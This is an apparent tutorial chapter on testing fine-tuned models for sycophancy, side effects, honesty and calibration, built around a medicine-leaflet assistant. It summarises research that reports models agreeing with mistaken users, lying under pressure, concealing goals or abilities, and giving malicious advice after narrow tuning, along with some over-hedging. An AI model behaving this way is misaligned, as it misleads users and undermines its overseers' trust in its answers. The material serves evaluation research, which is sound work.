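A model can also score as less sycophantic by not changing its answers. Yao and colleagues point out that larger leads make wrong answers harder to correct, as well as making right answers less likely to change under pressure. If the leaflet assistant has misread "four weeks" as "six weeks" and the user quotes the sentence, the assistant should correct its answer. A penalty for agreement could discourage this if the detector misclassified the user's correction as a false belief.

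Suppose a developer runs 100 conversations in which the assistant is right and the user wrongly objects, and 100 in which the assistant is wrong and the user corrects it. Model A changes its answer in 40 of the first group and 90 of the second, while model B changes its answer in 10 of the first and 30 of the second. Model B would score better on a test with only the first group. But if every change in the first group is to a wrong answer and every change in the second is to the right one, model A ends with 150 right answers across both groups and model B with 120.

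Yao and colleagues want a model to keep a firmly held answer when the user merely objects, give more weight to credible sources, and give way more readily when it was unsure. Some of the checkpoints they tested did each of these things, but none did all three. When a user's reply named a wrong alternative, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct changed its answer on nearly all the questions where its first answer had the smallest lead, and on about a quarter of those where the lead was largest. OLMo 2 changed its answer on every question where the lead was largest. A developer should therefore test objections that vary in the evidence behind them as well as in correctness, using bare doubt, a confident assertion and an exact quotation from the leaflet.

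## Testing for effects outside the dataset's subject

Fine-tuning a model on medicine leaflets can also change its answers about history or money, because the same weights produce all of its answers. The model can forget things it knew, or it can keep its abilities but pick up a habit the developer didn't mean to teach.

Suppose a developer rewrites 1,000 of the leaflet assistant's example answers to sound kinder, and none of the users in them is wrong about anything. A model can fit the new answers by adding sympathy without changing its advice. It can reach the same loss by adding sympathy and avoiding unwelcome news, since no user in the dataset needs correcting. The dataset therefore doesn't determine which habit the model learns. That depends partly on pretraining, and in ordinary human writing, kindness and a reluctance to contradict often go together.

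### Five models tuned for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford researchers Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether this happens. They took 1,617 public conversations between users and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They instructed GPT-4o to use caring language, reassure users and validate their feelings while leaving all facts unchanged. The instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

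They then used SFT to train five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the warm replies. The models' warmth levelled off after about two epochs, so the researchers used the checkpoints from that point. They compared these with the original models on four tests, which covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine, and disinformation such as conspiracy theories.

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%. Warm tuning raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points in a regression that accounted for differences between models and tests. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, so 7.4 is the safer figure for a plain question.

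The researchers also asked the same questions with short statements added about the user's mood, relationship with the model, or mistaken beliefs. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Added to the question | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any of three moods | 8.9 |
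| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and a mood | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate calculation, in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, so sadness accounts for most of the effect of mood. In one example, a user who felt down suggested that the Earth was flat, and the warm model offered sympathy and agreed. This is a bad pattern for a leaflet assistant, because a worried patient who has misread the leaflet really needs to be corrected.

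### Cold and neutral controls

Standard tests would have missed most of the damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer can't assume that refusals will stay the same after fine-tuning, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless data, made models less likely to refuse. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

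In the most informative control, Ibrahim and colleagues tuned the three largest models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. These "cold" models had error rates between 3 points above and 13 points below those of the original models, and consistently lower than those of the warm models. The difference between warm and cold was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. If tuning on these conversations were itself harmful, the cold models should have got worse too.

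However, the directness of a cold style may help a model give correct answers, which could hide some damage from the tuning itself. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing control by training models on the original replies. They used 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, about ten times as many. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, first after training on the original replies and then after training on warm ones.

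| Model | Misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9 / −9 | −2 / −6 | −2 / −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −9 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −3 / −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −3 / −2 | −14 / −5 | −10 / −9 |

Averaged over the nine cells, training on the original replies lowered scores by 6.3 points and training on the warm ones lowered them by 5.9. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause was the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not warmth.

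That conclusion is convincing for these three models, but it doesn't explain why cold tuning left larger models unharmed. Small models trained on ten times the data probably forgot more, and the smallest model in the Oxford study also showed signs of ordinary forgetting. The table also covers only plain questions, where the warmth effect was weaker. Shi and colleagues included a sycophancy test, but before any tuning the three models gave a non-sycophantic answer only 4% to 6% of the time, so they had little room to get worse.

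Their next experiment suggests that tone does matter for honesty. They tuned the models on 4,803 examples closer to the tests, with answers written by GPT-4o either in a warm tone throughout or in a tone that suited the subject. They then measured how often each model stuck to its own beliefs under pressure. The three models scored 27%, 22% and 55% for honesty after training on uniformly warm answers, and 42%, 51% and 62% after training on varied tones. The test has only 125 questions, and the varied set included firm answers to mistaken users, which may have taught honesty directly. Even so, a developer who wants a kind leaflet assistant would be wise to include training examples that correct people kindly.

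### Emergent misalignment

A dataset with one narrow flaw can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set, then asked the copies 44 questions likely to reveal malicious intent or support for illegal or unethical acts. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly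 rob a bank.

Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. This is a cleaner control than the cold replies, because the questions were the same and the answers were meant to differ only in correctness. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones, so someone skimming a dataset may miss the most damaging examples. With real data written by people, though, broad misalignment appeared only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

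How often such a model misbehaves depends heavily on the questions and the scoring. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment was uneven across test questions, and that the model's activations before the narrow tuning could partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that scoring the same outputs with another judge or threshold changes the result substantially, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. A single misalignment rate is therefore of limited use without a control scored the same way.

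The OpenAI team attributes this to the many kinds of character that the model already represents from its pretraining text. Training on bad advice about cars could teach the model thousands of separate errors, or it could strengthen one character who gives bad advice about everything. To look for such a character, the team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into separate features. One feature, named "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the tuned copies suppressed them.

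Reinforcement learning provided further support. A single reward for each wrong answer contains far less information than a full example, yet it also produced broad misalignment, which suggests that the model could easily change in this way. Some of these models referred to taking on a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

The explanation remains disputed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment, and found the effect sensitive to minor properties of the training data. It also casts some doubt on how easily developers can repair a model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* at first found equally quick repairs, but differences in response length largely explained them. OpenAI's result may have a different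 cause, but developers should retest a repaired model instead of assuming that 200 good examples were enough.

### Bad advice and dishonesty

A loss of honesty can be harder to spot than malicious answers, because the model may still sound normal. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct or wrong answers in three subjects, then tested whether it contradicted its own beliefs under pressure. On one part of the test, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. On questions about disinformation, however, the result for mathematics was the opposite.

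A second test measured how often the models answered deceptively. The rate was 26.9% for the untuned model, 22.2% for the model trained on correct medical answers, and 34.5% for the one trained on seriously wrong medical answers. Training on severely insecure code left the rate almost unchanged at 26.8%, so bad data doesn't always make a model more deceptive.

Hu and colleagues also mixed small amounts of wrong medical advice into an ordinary instruction dataset. They emphasise the result for Qwen2.5 7B, whose honesty score fell by more than 20% with 1% bad data, but Llama's fell by only 8%. On the deception test, Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% with clean data to 26.3% with one bad example for every five ordinary ones. The percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so the increase is about 13 answers and could partly be chance. Llama was less deceptive with 5% bad data than with none.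 General ability scores barely changed in either model, so they didn't reveal these effects.

### Whether honesty spreads too

If bad habits can spread from a narrow dataset, good ones might too. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make models more honest in five situations without training on those situations. Two used the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7, which gave false answers under certain kinds of pressure. The other three used models trained to conceal something, such as a goal or an ability to solve mathematics problems.

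The training data began with about 10,000 system prompts that told Claude to deceive users, for example by playing down faults in their cars. In some conversations, the user asked whether the model had deceptive goals, and the model admitted in the example answer that it did. In others, the model had already lied, and it confessed in the example answer.

On average, honesty training raised the share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated data can also undo a model's earlier training to lie, so the researchers tuned other copies on code, general instructions or web text for comparison. Honesty training had a clearly larger effect than any of these. In another experiment, they tried to train a model to be honest only in a special mode, but it also became more honest outside that mode.

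The results varied a lot between situations. The best combination reached about 80% or more in three of them and recovered 58% of the hidden ability in the mathematics case. For the model with a hidden goal, honesty training achieved only 36%, compared with 10% for prompting alone.

The average also mixes very different kinds of falsehood. In one of the two situations with ordinary Claude, the starting rate was zero because the researchers had kept only questions that Claude answered falsely. The other situation resembled some of the training data. The model that hid its mathematical ability may have treated its wrong answers as right. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving raise this as a general problem, since models trained to lie often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say.

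Casademunt and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by studying Chinese open-weight models that developers had trained to censor political subjects. Qwen3 models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally gave correct ones, which suggests they had the information. General honesty training was among the most reliable ways to make their answers more truthful.

Honesty can therefore spread to new situations, but the evidence doesn't show that it spreads as easily as misalignment. Anthropic's data covered thousands of different deceptive instructions, while the bad car advice covered one subject. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, training on correct medical answers lowered deception by only about five points, which could be due to chance. A developer can't assume that accurate leaflet answers will make the assistant honest about everything else.

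### A test plan with a control model

Comparing the tuned model only with its parent, the model it was tuned from, can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of tuning on any data. Suppose the parent gets 10% of unrelated questions wrong, a model tuned on neutral data gets 13% wrong, and the leaflet assistant gets 21% wrong. Tuning itself probably explains 3 points of the 11-point increase, and something about the leaflet data explains the other 8.

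1. Train a control model from the same parent. To test a change of tone, use the same prompts with the original answers. To test a change of subject, use ordinary conversations on mixed subjects with the same number of answer tokens. Keep the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs the same. If the budget allows, repeat both runs and add a model with the opposite tone.

2. Choose questions outside the dataset's subject. For a leaflet assistant, these might cover history, personal finance and disputes with a neighbour. Include some that could reveal bad intentions, some harmful requests that the model should refuse, and some that put pressure on it to contradict its own earlier answer.

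3. Ask each factual question in four versions: plain, from a sad user, from a user with a mistaken belief, and from a sad user with the same mistaken belief. Ask for free-form answers, since patients don't choose between A and B.

4. Give all the questions to the parent, the control and the tuned model. Use the same judge and scoring rules throughout, hide which model wrote each answer, and have a person check a sample. Record refusals, incoherent answers and length separately, so that a model doesn't appear safer because it refuses more or writes less.

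5. Compare the models question by question. Suppose that out of 500 questions, the tuned model alone is wrong on 40 and the control alone is wrong on 15. The gap is 5 points, and if the two models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in a thousand tests. Ibrahim and colleagues used this kind of paired test.

6. Use the pattern to decide what to change. If the control is also worse than the parent, try a lower learning rate or less training. If only the tuned model is worse, inspect its example answers for errors and unwanted habits. If it fails mainly with sad or mistaken users, add examples that correct such users kindly, then run the whole test again with new questions.

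## Deciding whether the tuned model is more helpful and more honest

Before a release, the developer has to compare the tuned model with its parent, because users would otherwise get the parent. The developer has to use prompts that played no part in training or in choosing a checkpoint, and raters who don't know which model wrote which answer. Honesty has to be tested separately, since people often can't tell from an answer whether the model was guessing. The developer should write down the thresholds for release before seeing any results.

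### How OpenAI tested InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes an early comparison between a tuned model and its parent. OpenAI used prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Hired raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of its parent, GPT-3, 85% of the time. When the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71%. Part of InstructGPT's lead therefore came from GPT-3's weaker prompt, so a fair test gives the parent a good prompt too.

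The researchers also checked whether the test favoured their model. They repeated it with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and with raters who had produced none of the training data. Neither change affected the results much.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" measures truthfulness rather than honesty, because there was no way to find out what the model believed. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

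RLHF also lowered scores on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag), and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced these losses and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on the other three.

InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much as well. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. They suspected it hedged because they had told raters to reward humility.

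### The helpfulness test

Suppose the developer of the leaflet assistant collects 400 new questions from patients and has both models answer them. For each question, one rater sees the two answers in random order and picks the better one. The tuned model wins 228 times, or 57%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 400) = 0.049

so the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 62%. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about six times in a thousand tests.

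The formula assumes 400 independent judgements. If four people had judged the same 100 questions and always agreed, the developer would have only 100 independent judgements, and the interval would run from 47% to 67%.

Length could explain some of the wins. Stiennon and colleagues' correction subtracts *c* × ln(length ratio) from the log-odds of winning, where *c* is the effect of length. Here the log-odds before correction are ln(228 ÷ 172), or 0.28. The table uses an assumed value of 1 for *c* and doesn't account for any uncertainty about it.

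| Tuned model's answers | Corrected win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same length as the parent's | 57.0% | 52% to 62% |
| 5% longer | 55.8% | 51% to 61% |
| 20% longer | 52.5% | 48% to 57% |

If the tuned model's answers were 20% longer, the developer could no longer claim an improvement beyond length. But correcting for length can also discount a real improvement. If the answers are longer because they include the kidney warning, the extra length is part of what makes them better. The developer should read some of the pairs where the longer answer won to see whether the added text is useful. The rest of this example assumes the tuned answers are 5% longer.

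### Using a model as the judge

A language model can judge far more pairs of answers than people can, but its biases can easily be as large as the effect the developer wants to measure. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 57% of the time. If the tuned model's answer always came first, the tuned model would win 57% of these comparisons because of position bias alone. Randomizing the order cancels this bias on average.

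Models used as judges can also favour their own writing. Liu and colleagues' 2026 comparison of human and model summaries used all five models as judges but left out each model's verdicts on its own summaries. The judges ranked the human summary above a model's in 70% to 95% of comparisons, slightly more often than the human raters had. When the self-judgements were included, some comparisons between the human summaries and a particular model's reversed.

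After fine-tuning, excluding a model's judgements of its own answers may not be enough to prevent biased judging. If a frontier model wrote the leaflet assistant's example answers, it may favour the assistant for writing like it does, so a judge from a different developer is safer.

### The honesty test

For the honesty test, the developer writes 100 new questions about medicines, leaves the leaflets out of the prompts, and tells both models that they may decline to answer.

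| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 55 | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| After tuning | 62 | 35 | 3 | 27 |

Accuracy rises from 55% to 62%, so a test that counted only right answers would show an improvement. If the test also subtracts one point for each error, the score falls from 35 to 27.

The tuned model declined 22 fewer questions and gave 7 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. If nothing else changed, it guessed on those 22 questions and was right about a third of the time. Those guesses raise the total score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 7/15 (about 0.47) of the credit for a right one. That condition could hold in a quiz game but is unlikely to hold for advice about doses.

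### Do ordinary tests reward guessing?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace false answers to both pretraining and testing. A fact such as an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but they argue that common tests discourage this.

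Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with even a small chance of being right therefore gets a better expected score by guessing than by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, admitting ignorance might still score below a fair answer containing a false statement.

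They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. If the model has probability *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. The table applies these penalties to the leaflet results. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

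| Threshold | Penalty per error | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 55 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 35 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −5 | −43 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −125 | −253 |

These rows come from rescoring the same answers. In a proper test, the developer would put each threshold in the prompt and run the questions again. A good model should decline to answer more often as the threshold rises.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it's less clear how much of the guessing it explains. Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment in which a developer changed the scoring and got a model that guessed less. Kang's team found that SFT on unfamiliar facts also teaches models to guess. Raters who don't check facts can reward guessing too, so a developer who ignored every public leaderboard could still end up with the tuned model in this example.

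Another objection is that penalizing wrong answers can reward a model for saying nothing. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) subtract the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, as in the leaflet test. They point out that a model that declined all 6,000 of their questions would score 0 and would have ranked fourth of the 36 models they tested. However, every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. Kalai and colleagues also concede that "right, wrong or declined" is too coarse, because some errors matter more than others and a model can express doubt by hedging or asking a question. Even so, counting all three outcomes is better than counting only the right answers.

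Frontier models have improved a lot on this kind of test. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found only three models with scores above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it failed to get right. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, which covers newer models, later listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with a score of 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on that list, at 57%, but came third with a score of 20.

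In more recent figures from Artificial Analysis, the top three models by score were Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, though, at 68%, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. A model can raise its score or its accuracy by knowing more, so a higher score doesn't by itself show greater honesty.

### Calibration

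The leaflet assistant's 35 wrong answers could be guesses or sincere mistakes. The developer can investigate by checking the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its chosen answers to medical exam questions an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were right.

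The expected calibration error measures calibration over a whole test. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its group. Suppose the tuned leaflet assistant gives 60 of its 97 answers a probability of 0.95, but only 42 of them are right, a gap of 25 points. It gives the other 37 a probability of 0.6, and 20 are right, a gap of about 6 points. The expected calibration error is then 17.7 points.

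In this case, most of the extra errors would probably be sincere, because the model gives wrong answers high probabilities. Telling it to decline when unsure wouldn't help much. If the wrong answers had low probabilities but the model still stated them without hedging, the developer could train it to express uncertainty, or have the system withhold those answers.

Post-training can damage calibration. OpenAI's 2023 charts, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and that instruction tuning can break this. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured a calibration error of 25.2% on medical questions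 for Llama 3.1 8B after SFT and DPO. Its method reduced the error to 5.4% by using a pretrained model to adjust the tuned model's confidence values.

Preference training may be part of the cause of poor calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), each of three corrections improved the calibration of DPO models based on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and further fine-tuning designed for calibration gave the lowest error. Another correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. This helps a system that uses the probabilities to withhold doubtful answers, but it doesn't change which answer has the highest probability.

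Tuning doesn't always damage calibration, though. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base models, across several sizes and all three confidence measures. These studies used different models, data and measures of confidence, so a developer can't use them to predict the effect of a new tuning run and needs to run the same calibration test on the parent and the tuned model.

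### Separating lies from errors

A model can also be well calibrated on neutral questions and still give false answers under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by comparing a model's statement under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief, which the paper defines as an answer the model gives consistently without pressure.

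Suppose a leaflet says not to give a syrup to children under two. In the pressure prompt, the model has to promote the syrup for its manufacturer, and a parent asks whether a baby can take it.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not for under-twos | Safe for all ages | Lie |
| Safe for all ages | Safe for all ages | Honest but inaccurate |
| Not for under-twos | Changes the subject | Evasive |
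| Varies from one attempt to the next | Safe for all ages | No belief, so not a lie |

MASK has 1,500 examples, 500 of them kept private. Researchers ask the model the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no topics, add two indirect questions to check that its belief is consistent. A judge model then extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. On 150 examples, the final result matched manual labels 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models' scores may come from the judge's errors.

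In early 2025, Ren and colleagues tested models with prompts they had designed to provoke lies. Lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. These rates don't estimate how often a model lies in ordinary use. Models trained with more compute had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more.

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that developers have reported MASK scores for only a few newer models. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that training for honesty reduced lying, as measured by MASK. The company, now called SpaceXAI, lists a test named "MASK-Rectified" in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. Without knowing what changed in the renamed version, readers can't tell whether its scores are comparable with the 2025 rates.

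Evasive answers need their own count here, as declined answers do in the factual test. In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one reader suggested leaving evasive answers out of the score, but one of the benchmark's creators defended keeping them in the total because a model that always evades tells no outright lies. That is reasonable for a measure of lying, but a leaflet assistant that evaded every question would be useless.

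### The release decision

The developer set these limits before the test.

| Measure | Limit | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the parent | Interval above 50%, with and without length correction | 52% to 62%, and 51% to 61% | Yes |
| Right minus wrong | Falls by no more than 3 points | Falls by 8 | No |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | Rise by no more than 5 | Rise by 15 | No |

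The developer should not release this model. The gain in helpfulness is real, but a better-liked answer for one patient can't make up for a wrong dose for another. Some of the gain may also come from the model's guesses, because raters who didn't check the facts may have preferred a confident answer to "I don't know". The developer should therefore recalculate the win rate using only the questions that both models answered.

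With only 100 questions, the change in score is uncertain. If only the 22 formerly declined questions changed, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 1, which is a good reason to use 500 questions next time. The rise in wrong answers is much clearer, since 15 questions moved from declined to wrong and none moved the other way. The limits apply to the measured results, and they can't constrain a developer who reinterprets them after the model fails.

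According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set a 50% limit for dishonesty in 2025 and, a week later, announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. In the model card, xAI said the result was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the coding model widely as a general assistant. That may be a sensible reason for a different limit on coding models, but xAI should have set it before testing one.

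For now, the leaflet service should keep using the parent model. The developer can find the training pairs that contain facts the parent didn't know, replace or remove them, and tune again. The new model also has to pass the tests for forgetting, faithfulness and sycophancy, with a control model for comparison.

The developer should choose one checkpoint before the final test and use new questions for each new attempt. If ten checkpoints were no better than the parent and each had its own 400 comparisons, the chance that at least one passed the helpfulness limit by luck would be about 22%.
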